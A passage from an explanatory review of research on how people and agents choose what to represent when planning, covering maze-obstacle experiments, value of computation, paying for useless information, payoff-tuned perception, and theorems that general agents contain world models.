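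The researchers expected people to plan with only some of the obstacles in mind. In their model, a representation c is a list of obstacles that the planner takes into account, and the planner treats the places where the other obstacles are as open floor. The planner finds the best route on this simplified map and then follows it in the real maze. The value of the representation is:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

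Here U(π_c) is the payoff of the planned route in the real maze, where each step subtracts one point, and |c| is the number of obstacles on the list. So each obstacle the planner keeps in mind also subtracts one point.

For example, a maze might have two routes. The left one would take 10 steps but is blocked by obstacle A, and the right one is open and takes 14. Obstacle B is in a corner, away from both routes.

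| Obstacles represented | What happens in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | The planner goes left and gets stuck at A | Very low |
| B | The planner goes left and gets stuck at A | Very low |
| A | The planner goes right and arrives in 14 steps | −15 |
| A and B | The planner goes right and arrives in 14 steps | −16 |

The planner should represent only A, even though the best route doesn't go near it. Ho and colleagues assumed that people choose representations by a softmax rule, with a setting they fixed in advance. With that setting, a representation that is one point better is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen.

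The model's predictions matched the ratings well, and people had noticed most of the obstacles that it was likely to include. In a further experiment, 78 people solved mazes with relevant obstacles, like A, that were far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared when the participants started to move. Afterwards, participants had to choose which of two locations had contained an obstacle. They were more accurate and more confident about obstacles that the model included.

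People might remember some obstacles better just because they are easier to see or because the dot passed close to them. To check this, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for these two groups' memory. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and they looked more often and for longer at the obstacles the model included.

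Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten alternative predictors. Some came from theories in which people search through possible routes and notice obstacles only as a side effect. Others were simple distances, such as how far an obstacle is from the goal. For this comparison, they used a version of the model in which people can revise their representation as they plan. Across nine measures, removing this model from the combined prediction always caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy. The alternatives therefore explain some of what people notice, but not all of what the model explains.

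The ten predictors did not include prediction error, so the comparison doesn't test predictive processing directly. But the obstacles were in new places in every maze, and the design didn't make the relevant ones more surprising than the others. Reducing all errors equally therefore wouldn't explain why the brain favoured the relevant obstacles. Predictive processing can explain the result if the person's goal also affects which errors the brain corrects, as it could in active inference.

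### How people find the right details

Finding the best representation takes more work than the planning it simplifies. With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible lists of obstacles to represent, and Ho and colleagues' program planned a route for every one, though they didn't suggest that people do this. Their model is a standard for what to represent. Like bounded optimality, it doesn't explain how a mind could meet that standard.

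*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. A person starts to imagine a route with almost nothing represented, scans the area just ahead and adds an object only when it matters for the next few steps. They never have to compare whole representations, because they build one as they plan. The researchers tested this on Ho and colleagues' maze task and on a task in which people predict how a physical scene will develop.

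Visual attention also influences what people represent. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of Ho and colleagues' datasets (161 and 162 participants) and ran a new experiment in which 35 people planned while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. In all three datasets, people who noticed an obstacle also tended to notice its nearest neighbours, whether or not those were relevant. People's ratings were closer to the original model when the relevant obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right.

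The researchers therefore added a spotlight to the model, which averages each obstacle's predicted probability with the mean for its neighbours within three squares. If two obstacles with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are each other's only neighbours, both end up at 0.5. The revised model predicted people's ratings better in all three datasets. In the new experiment, however, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were on one side, the original model did better.

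Participants solved mazes faster when their awareness differed more from the original model's predictions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people benefit from representing only what they need. As da Silva Castanheira and colleagues point out, other features of a maze might affect both awareness and speed. The mazes were also easy enough that people solved 95% of them in under 20 seconds without straying far from the best route, so a poor representation may have done little harm. The experiments are still better evidence about what people notice than about how much noticing it helps them.

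People also simplify problems by dividing them into stages. In a large experiment, *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* found that a model in which people choose subgoals that make planning easier predicted their actual choices well.

### Which steps of a plan people examine

A planner also has to decide which possible steps to think about, and thoughts are harder to observe than eye movements. Researchers have studied these decisions with a task called Mouselab-MDP, in which people have to click to reveal the information they want to plan with. In the first of four experiments, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps across a web, winning or losing 5 or 10 points at each stop. Before moving, they could click on a stop to reveal its value, but they had to wait three seconds after each click.

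The researchers used the value of computation to work out the best clicking strategy, weighing the benefit of each thought against the wait. Participants earned an average of 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, but 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. They usually examined the route that looked best so far, which the best strategy also tends to do.

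The later experiments tested whether people would change their strategy if the web changed. When the large wins and losses were all next to the start, people compared the first stops of different routes. When the large wins and losses were at the far ends, people looked along one route to its end. In a third experiment, people could click on any stop at any time, and they began at the far ends if the large values were there. The value of computation predicts each of these patterns, while no single rule of thumb explains them all.

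People also departed from the best strategy in consistent ways:

- When it made no difference where they began, they strongly preferred to start with the nearest stops and work forwards.
- They paid too little attention to how far the best route was ahead of the next best when deciding whether to stop clicking.
- In one version of the web, a simple rule predicted their clicks better than the optimal model. The rule was to keep examining the most promising route until it was far enough ahead of the others.

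In the fourth experiment, 93 people looked up hotel prices to plan a road trip. The optimal model predicted their searches better than any other model only after the researchers added a preference for working forwards. That preference may be sensible outside the laboratory, where people often have to start from where they are to find out which places they can reach.

In a doctoral dissertation, Felso used the same task to ask whether planning that looks poor might be the best choice given the mental burdens a person faces. Someone who finds it tiring to think far ahead, for example, might be right to stop early. A model that included several such burdens explained people's planning better than simpler models. But adding a burden to a model can explain almost any departure from good planning after the fact, much as a suitable prior can make almost any behaviour look like surprise minimisation.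 Independent evidence of the burden would help, such as a person's choices in a different task.

A more basic limitation of the clicking task is that each click reveals a number the participant couldn't have worked out, so the experiments are as much about seeking observations as about thinking. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* is a useful complement because chess players can already see the whole board and only have to decide how to use their own thinking. As its title indicates, the paper links the time players spend on a move to how much the extra thinking is worth.

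### Paying for useless information

These experiments mostly support the view that people seek information because it is useful, but people also want information they can't use. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave 40 people a series of lotteries with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose a set of cards whose majority colour revealed the result, or a similar-looking set unrelated to it. The informative set was free in some rounds and reduced any winnings by 1, 3 or 5 cents in others.

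The result was already fixed, so the information couldn't help anyone win more. Someone who cared only about money would have had no preference between the sets when both were free and would never have paid for the informative one. But people chose the informative set far more than half the time when both were free, and sometimes even when it cost 5 cents. Across all rounds, they chose it 44% of the time and gave up about 2.9% of their available winnings.

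Bennett and colleagues fitted two models to these choices. In the first, people valued only money, and one adjustable number per person set how randomly they chose. The second added a number for how much the person disliked remaining uncertain. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 people better, even after a penalty for the extra number, and it also did better when the researchers left out the rounds with free information. This is strong evidence that something besides money influenced the choices, but weaker evidence that the reason was a dislike of uncertainty, because the first model had no way to represent any interest in useless information.

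Active inference rewards information gain even when the agent can't use it, but only some versions predict this finding. Participants learned the result at the end of the wait whichever cards they watched. An agent that plans over its future beliefs therefore expects to gain one bit either way, so a bonus for information gives it no reason to prefer the informative set. Standard expected free energy does favour that set, but only because it leaves out future learning. It counts the final result as new information even if the cards have already revealed it.

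Counting information about the cards themselves makes the problem worse. If each card is equally likely to be red or black, five cards provide five bits. The result adds a sixth bit with the useless set but nothing with the informative set. An agent that planned ahead and wanted as much information as possible about both the cards and the result would therefore choose the useless set.

People apparently wanted to know the result *sooner*, which is what Bennett and colleagues' second model represents. With fair cards, the informative set reduces the average uncertainty about the result step by step:

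| Cards revealed | Uncertainty with the informative set (bits) | Uncertainty with the useless set (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

A second experiment, with 40 new participants, varied the speed of the cards. If every second of uncertainty were equally unpleasant, people should have wanted the informative set more when the wait was longer. They wanted it slightly less, so the model doesn't fully explain the effect of time.

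In later experiments listed in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, people also exerted themselves physically or endured pain to learn results they couldn't change. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted even high levels of pain in nearly half the rounds to find out early how a coin-flip lottery had turned out. They were more willing when the expected reward was higher and when the two possible rewards were further apart.

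This effect of the stakes is hard to explain by information gain alone, because the flip of a fair coin provides one bit whether it decides between 1 and 2 cents or between 1 cent and a dollar. People seem to want information about things that matter to them, even when they can't act on it. A bonus that grows with the stakes could describe this, but then the agent's utilities would help determine what it is curious about.

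Bayesian decision theory also offers possible explanations, one of which is that the information saves thought. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* adapts a model by Pierson and Goodman in which people want to know whether an event will happen so that they can decide whether to plan for it. Someone who knows can skip the planning if the event won't happen. If the event has probability p, knowing saves an average of (1 − p) times the effort of planning, compared with planning without knowing. With an even chance and a plan that takes 4 units of effort, the information saves 2 units on average, although it can't change the event. This is a good reason to want exam results early, but a weak reason to want the result of a 20-cent lottery early, because there is hardly anything to plan.

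Alternatively, curiosity may be a habit that usually serves people well. Bennett and colleagues suggest that valuing information in general may help when it is too hard to work out how a particular piece will be useful. The bonus in active inference similarly helps a planner that ignores future learning. On this view, people paid for useless cards because they applied a generally good rule in an artificial situation.

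Choices alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model would predict the same choices if they rewrote its penalty for uncertainty as a reward for information. They suggest that brain recordings might distinguish the two, because the brain processes pleasant and unpleasant things in different circuits.

### Measuring the two motives separately

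Behaviour can still show *how much* information matters compared with other rewards. Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, propose to measure this by giving each motive its own weight. If s is the situation, a is an action and y is a possible outcome, the value of the action is:

V(a | s) = α(s) × [Σ P(y | s, a) × U(y | s, a) − U(s)] − β(s) × D(P(y | s, a) ‖ P(y | s))

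The first part, weighted by α, is how much the action is expected to improve on the present situation. The second, weighted by β, is a penalty for prediction error, measured by how far the action moves the probabilities of the outcomes. If experiments found that α was close to zero in some situation, prediction error alone would explain behaviour there, whereas if β was close to zero, prediction error would explain none of it.

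Hemmatian and colleagues think both weights are necessary because people's attitude to uncertainty depends on what is at stake. A student practising for an exam looks for problems she is unsure about, but during the exam she avoids untested methods. They argue that no theory based only on reducing error or uncertainty explains this change. Decision theory explains it easily, because while she is practising, mistakes do little harm and what she learns is useful later.

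Their criticism applies to versions of the free-energy principle that try to do without separate preferences. They explicitly exempt models that add them, and this exemption would cover an active inference agent whose preference table, C, is independent of its beliefs.

The formula also can't settle anything yet, because it doesn't explain the choices in the card experiment. The chances of winning are the same with either set, so when the informative cards are free, the formula gives both sets the same value, whatever the weights. Hemmatian and colleagues say researchers could replace the penalty for prediction error with a term for reducing uncertainty, but that term would also have to take into account when the uncertainty ends.

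Another difficulty is that the weights can change with the situation. A researcher who estimates new weights for every experiment can fit very different behaviour without learning why it differs. The proposal would be easier to test if weights from one experiment had to predict choices in another. Hemmatian and colleagues present no data and leave the method of estimating the weights to a later article.

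In none of the experiments described here were active inference and a full Bayesian planner both fitted to the same people's choices, so the results can't show which predicts better. A fair comparison would give both models the same preferences and the same number of adjustable parameters, and let both plan over future beliefs. It could then vary how useful the information is, how much is at stake and how soon the answer would arrive anyway. If people's interest in useless information depended only on the number of bits, that would favour active inference's bonus for information. If their interest rose with the stakes, as it did when people accepted pain for information, the bonus would also have to depend on what the information was about.

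## When does useful learning require an accurate general model?

The participants in the maze experiments had one goal per maze, and a person with one goal can ignore a great deal. Most people and animals have many goals and can't always predict which will come next. An agent that has to be ready for every possible goal gains nothing from value equivalence, because only the true model works for all of them. Real agents have several goals but not every possible one, so how far a useful model can differ from the true one depends on how much more accuracy each added goal requires.

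### Perception tuned to payoffs

In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue that natural selection favours perception that tracks payoffs over perception that tracks the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue icon helps the user open or delete a file even though the file itself isn't blue.

Their evidence comes from evolutionary games, which Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) introduced to test whether selection favours accurate perception. Players compete for territories. The amount of a resource, such as water, in each territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The payoff is highest near 50, because either too much or too little water can kill an animal. Players see each territory only as one of four colours and must choose by colour.

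The accurate player's colours follow the order of the quantities: red up to 25, yellow up to 50, green up to 75 and blue above that. The payoff-tuned player sees blue when the quantity is near 50, red at both extremes, and the other two colours in between. Its colours therefore don't distinguish a drought from a flood, but they always indicate roughly how good a territory is.

Strategies then spread according to their payoffs. A strategy's share of the population, x, changes at the rate x × (f − φ), where f is the strategy's average payoff and φ is the average payoff of the whole population.

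In many simulated versions of the game, payoff-tuned players drove accurate ones to extinction. Adding territories or resources didn't help the accurate players. They had a chance only when the payoff always rose or always fell with the quantity, so that the order of the quantities revealed the order of the payoffs. Hoffman and colleagues think such cases are rare, because a body has to keep many quantities within limits.

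The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that the game handicaps the accurate player. That player's yellow and green categories meet exactly at the best quantity, so both cover the same payoffs. An accurate player whose yellow category ran from 40 to 60 would recognise the best territories, although the payoff-tuned player could still grade the others more finely. The commentary also objects that the players' behaviour strictly follows their perception, which confuses how an animal sees with what it does.

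*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) replaces the simulations with a proof that a strategy that maximises expected payoff without estimating the state of the world does consistently better than one that aims at the truth. Its advantage grows with the number of possible percepts. A Bayesian agent also maximises expected payoff, so this result is less of a threat to Bayesian decision theory than it seems. The Bayesian agent does so using probabilities for states of the world, which it can reuse when the payoffs change.

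### Perception for changing goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reply in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that the game gives each player only one goal. They describe a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty pools. If the frog only laid eggs, it could treat very fresh and very salty pools as the same. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell the two kinds of pool apart.

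To calculate the effect in a small example, suppose eleven pools are numbered from freshest to saltiest, with payoffs for laying eggs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The payoffs for finding larvae follow the same curve shifted four places towards fresh water, and the payoffs for hiding from predators follow it shifted four places towards salt water. The frog always knows which of these it needs and chooses between two random pools, but it can see only two colours.

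| How the frog divides the pools | Eggs | Larvae | Hiding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 against the rest (tuned to eggs) | 13.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1–5 against 6–11 (accurate) | 10.7 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

If the frog only laid eggs, the first division would be better. If it has all three needs equally often, the accurate division is.

Berke and colleagues let such divisions evolve. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that assigned red or green to eleven resources at random. In each generation, every agent made 100 choices, each with a payoff function drawn from a fixed set. The agents always knew the current payoffs but couldn't reassign the colours when the payoffs changed. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their colour assignments with occasional mutations. The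 researchers counted a division as accurate if a single boundary separated red from green, as in the second row of the table. Only about 1% of the possible divisions meet this condition.

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which an accurate division prevailed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% were mostly coincidences, because a division tuned to payoffs also follows the order of the resources when the payoff function is higher at one end.

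Two goals, rather than hundreds, can be enough to produce accurate perception if they are different enough. In a second set of simulations, agents had two payoff functions. When these were almost identical, only about 10% of simulations led to accurate perception. When they overlapped by half, 91% did, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did.

Most of the winning agents with 2,000 goals cut the range in half, so they saw the world accurately but in very little detail. The result depends on perception staying fixed, because an agent that could change its categories whenever its goal changed could have a payoff-tuned set for each goal. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still dispute whether goals can alter perception in this way. They also accept that payoff-tuned perception might suit an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle.

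### Two goals and four kinds of berry

An agent's model of how the world changes raises the same issue. Suppose the berries on the forager's bush go from unripe to ripe to soft to mouldy, and then the next crop starts unripe.

| State of the berries | Best act if she wants to eat | Best act if she wants to make wine |
|---|---|---|
| Unripe | Wait | Wait |
| Ripe | Pick | Wait |
| Soft | Move on | Pick |
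| Mouldy | Move on | Move on |

If she only ever wants to eat the berries, she can merge soft and mouldy ones into one category, "past eating", and lose nothing. If she only ever wants wine, she can merge unripe and ripe ones. If she wants both, she needs to distinguish all four states.

Suppose she keeps her three categories for eating and then takes up winemaking. Picking soft berries is worth 10, while picking mouldy ones is worth −6 because they spoil the batch. If a bush that is past eating is equally likely to be soft or mouldy, picking is worth 2 on average, so she picks from every such bush. If she could tell soft from mouldy, she would pick only the soft berries and average 5. Grouping the two together did no harm when she only ate the berries, but it now loses her an average of 3 per bush.

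Winemaking also gives her a reason to learn the probability p that soft berries will still be soft tomorrow. Picking today might be worth 10, while coming back tomorrow with a larger basket would be worth 15 if the berries are still soft and nothing otherwise. In that case, she should wait only if p is above 2/3. Different baskets would give different thresholds, so the more such choices she faces, the more precisely she needs to know p.

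Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about memory in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* An agent can ignore a difference between two environments if, for every goal, the same acts are close to optimal in both. But suppose soft berries keep for days in one valley and spoil overnight in the next, and nobody tells the forager which valley she is in. The bushes look identical, yet she should wait where the berries keep and pick where they spoil. To do well in both valleys, she must remember something that distinguishes them.

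The theorem also sets a minimum for how much her memories must differ between the two valleys. Suppose every good plan brings her to such a bush, the wrong act there loses 10, and she falls short of the best plan by at most 1 in either valley. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the probabilities of her memory states in the two valleys must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. She can meet this minimum without forming beliefs by Bayes' rule.

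### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know if it can achieve a wide range of goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state and doesn't choose at random.

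A simple goal is a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and a goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate the probability p of any transition. The error is at most:

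√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The observer does this by setting goals that work like bets. Suppose the forager will leave soft berries overnight on ten separate nights. She succeeds if she lights a fire first and the berries stay soft on at most r nights, or if she fetches water first and they stay soft on more than r nights. Neither the fire nor the water affects the berries, so her first action reveals only which outcome she is better placed to achieve.

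If p is 0.7, the probability of at most six soft nights is 0.35, and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. A competent forager therefore fetches water when r is 6 and lights a fire when r is 7. An observer who sees her switch at that point can infer that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, even if she has never calculated a probability.

For p = 0.7, the theorem's limits on the error are:

| Maximum failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
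|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that often fails must have a fairly accurate model if its performance guarantee extends to deep enough goals. The limits on the model's error are less informative about rare events. If berries poison one eater in a thousand, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could have an estimate of that risk that is off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability.

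Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to these agents. But the recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices by this agent put no limits on any transition probability. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that can tolerate failing at first, because it can wait until it has a goal and then learn what that goal requires. The forager can't wait if her first mistake might kill her.

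The theorem shows that the agent has a model in the sense that the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices, but the agent might not use that model to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. Above that, the method fails because an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two alternatives.

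Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the forager would rather rely on berries staying soft three nights out of three than on their spoiling on a single night, but would not rather rely on their staying soft four nights out of four. Let p be the chance that berries stay soft on a given night. If she is perfectly competent, p³ is at least 1 − p and p⁴ is at most 1 − p, so p is between 0.68 and 0.72.

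The result extends to agents that can't fully observe the state of the world, but only if their goals concern the real state, which means an agent might achieve a goal without noticing. If its goals concern only what it observes, it may need to know much less. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it can choose perfectly without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

### Generalists and specialists

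Few real agents are equally competent everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose actions based only on the current state and goal. They prove that any such imperfect agent will fall below any fixed standard of success once its goals are deep enough. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who require competence only up to a certain depth, but it makes their kind of generality harder to achieve as that depth increases.

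Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well at a set of goals that all depend on that transition, its choices determine the probability p with an error of at most:

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ × p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For p = 0.7, a failure rate of 0.05 and a depth of 10, the limit is about 0.06. The agent may be completely wrong about transitions that none of its goals depend on. For example, a winemaker could know exactly how fast soft berries spoil but have no idea what frost does to unripe ones. But the procedure for certifying an agent compares its choices with the true probability, so whoever uses it must already know that probability.

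Given these results, Demski and Falkovich have less to disagree about when the agent is general. If the agent may need almost any fact about its environment, learning everything wastes little effort, and learning only what is useful leads to much the same model. An agent whose goals depend on its own data has another reason to learn more than its present goals require. None of this favours predictive processing over Bayesian theory. Richens and colleagues think their theorem supports theories that assume agents have world models, including active inference, but a Bayesian planner has a world model too.

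A specialist still has good reason to leave things out of its model, and a severely limited agent has to, because it can't store a model detailed enough for every goal. It must therefore decide which goals to prepare for, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision.

Engineers face a similar problem with models trained on expert behaviour. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether such models can predict what happens when a new goal combines familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways, which is still difficult for them. *AnyGoal* argues that training on every combination is unrealistic, and unnecessary if a model learns the local mechanisms through which actions take effect. In the forager's case, that would mean learning how berries spoil rather than memorising what winemakers usually do.

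People may not learn a general model even when changing goals make it worthwhile. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* reports two experiments that varied how much people could expect to gain by learning the causal structure of a changing environment. The participants didn't build causal representations of the environment.
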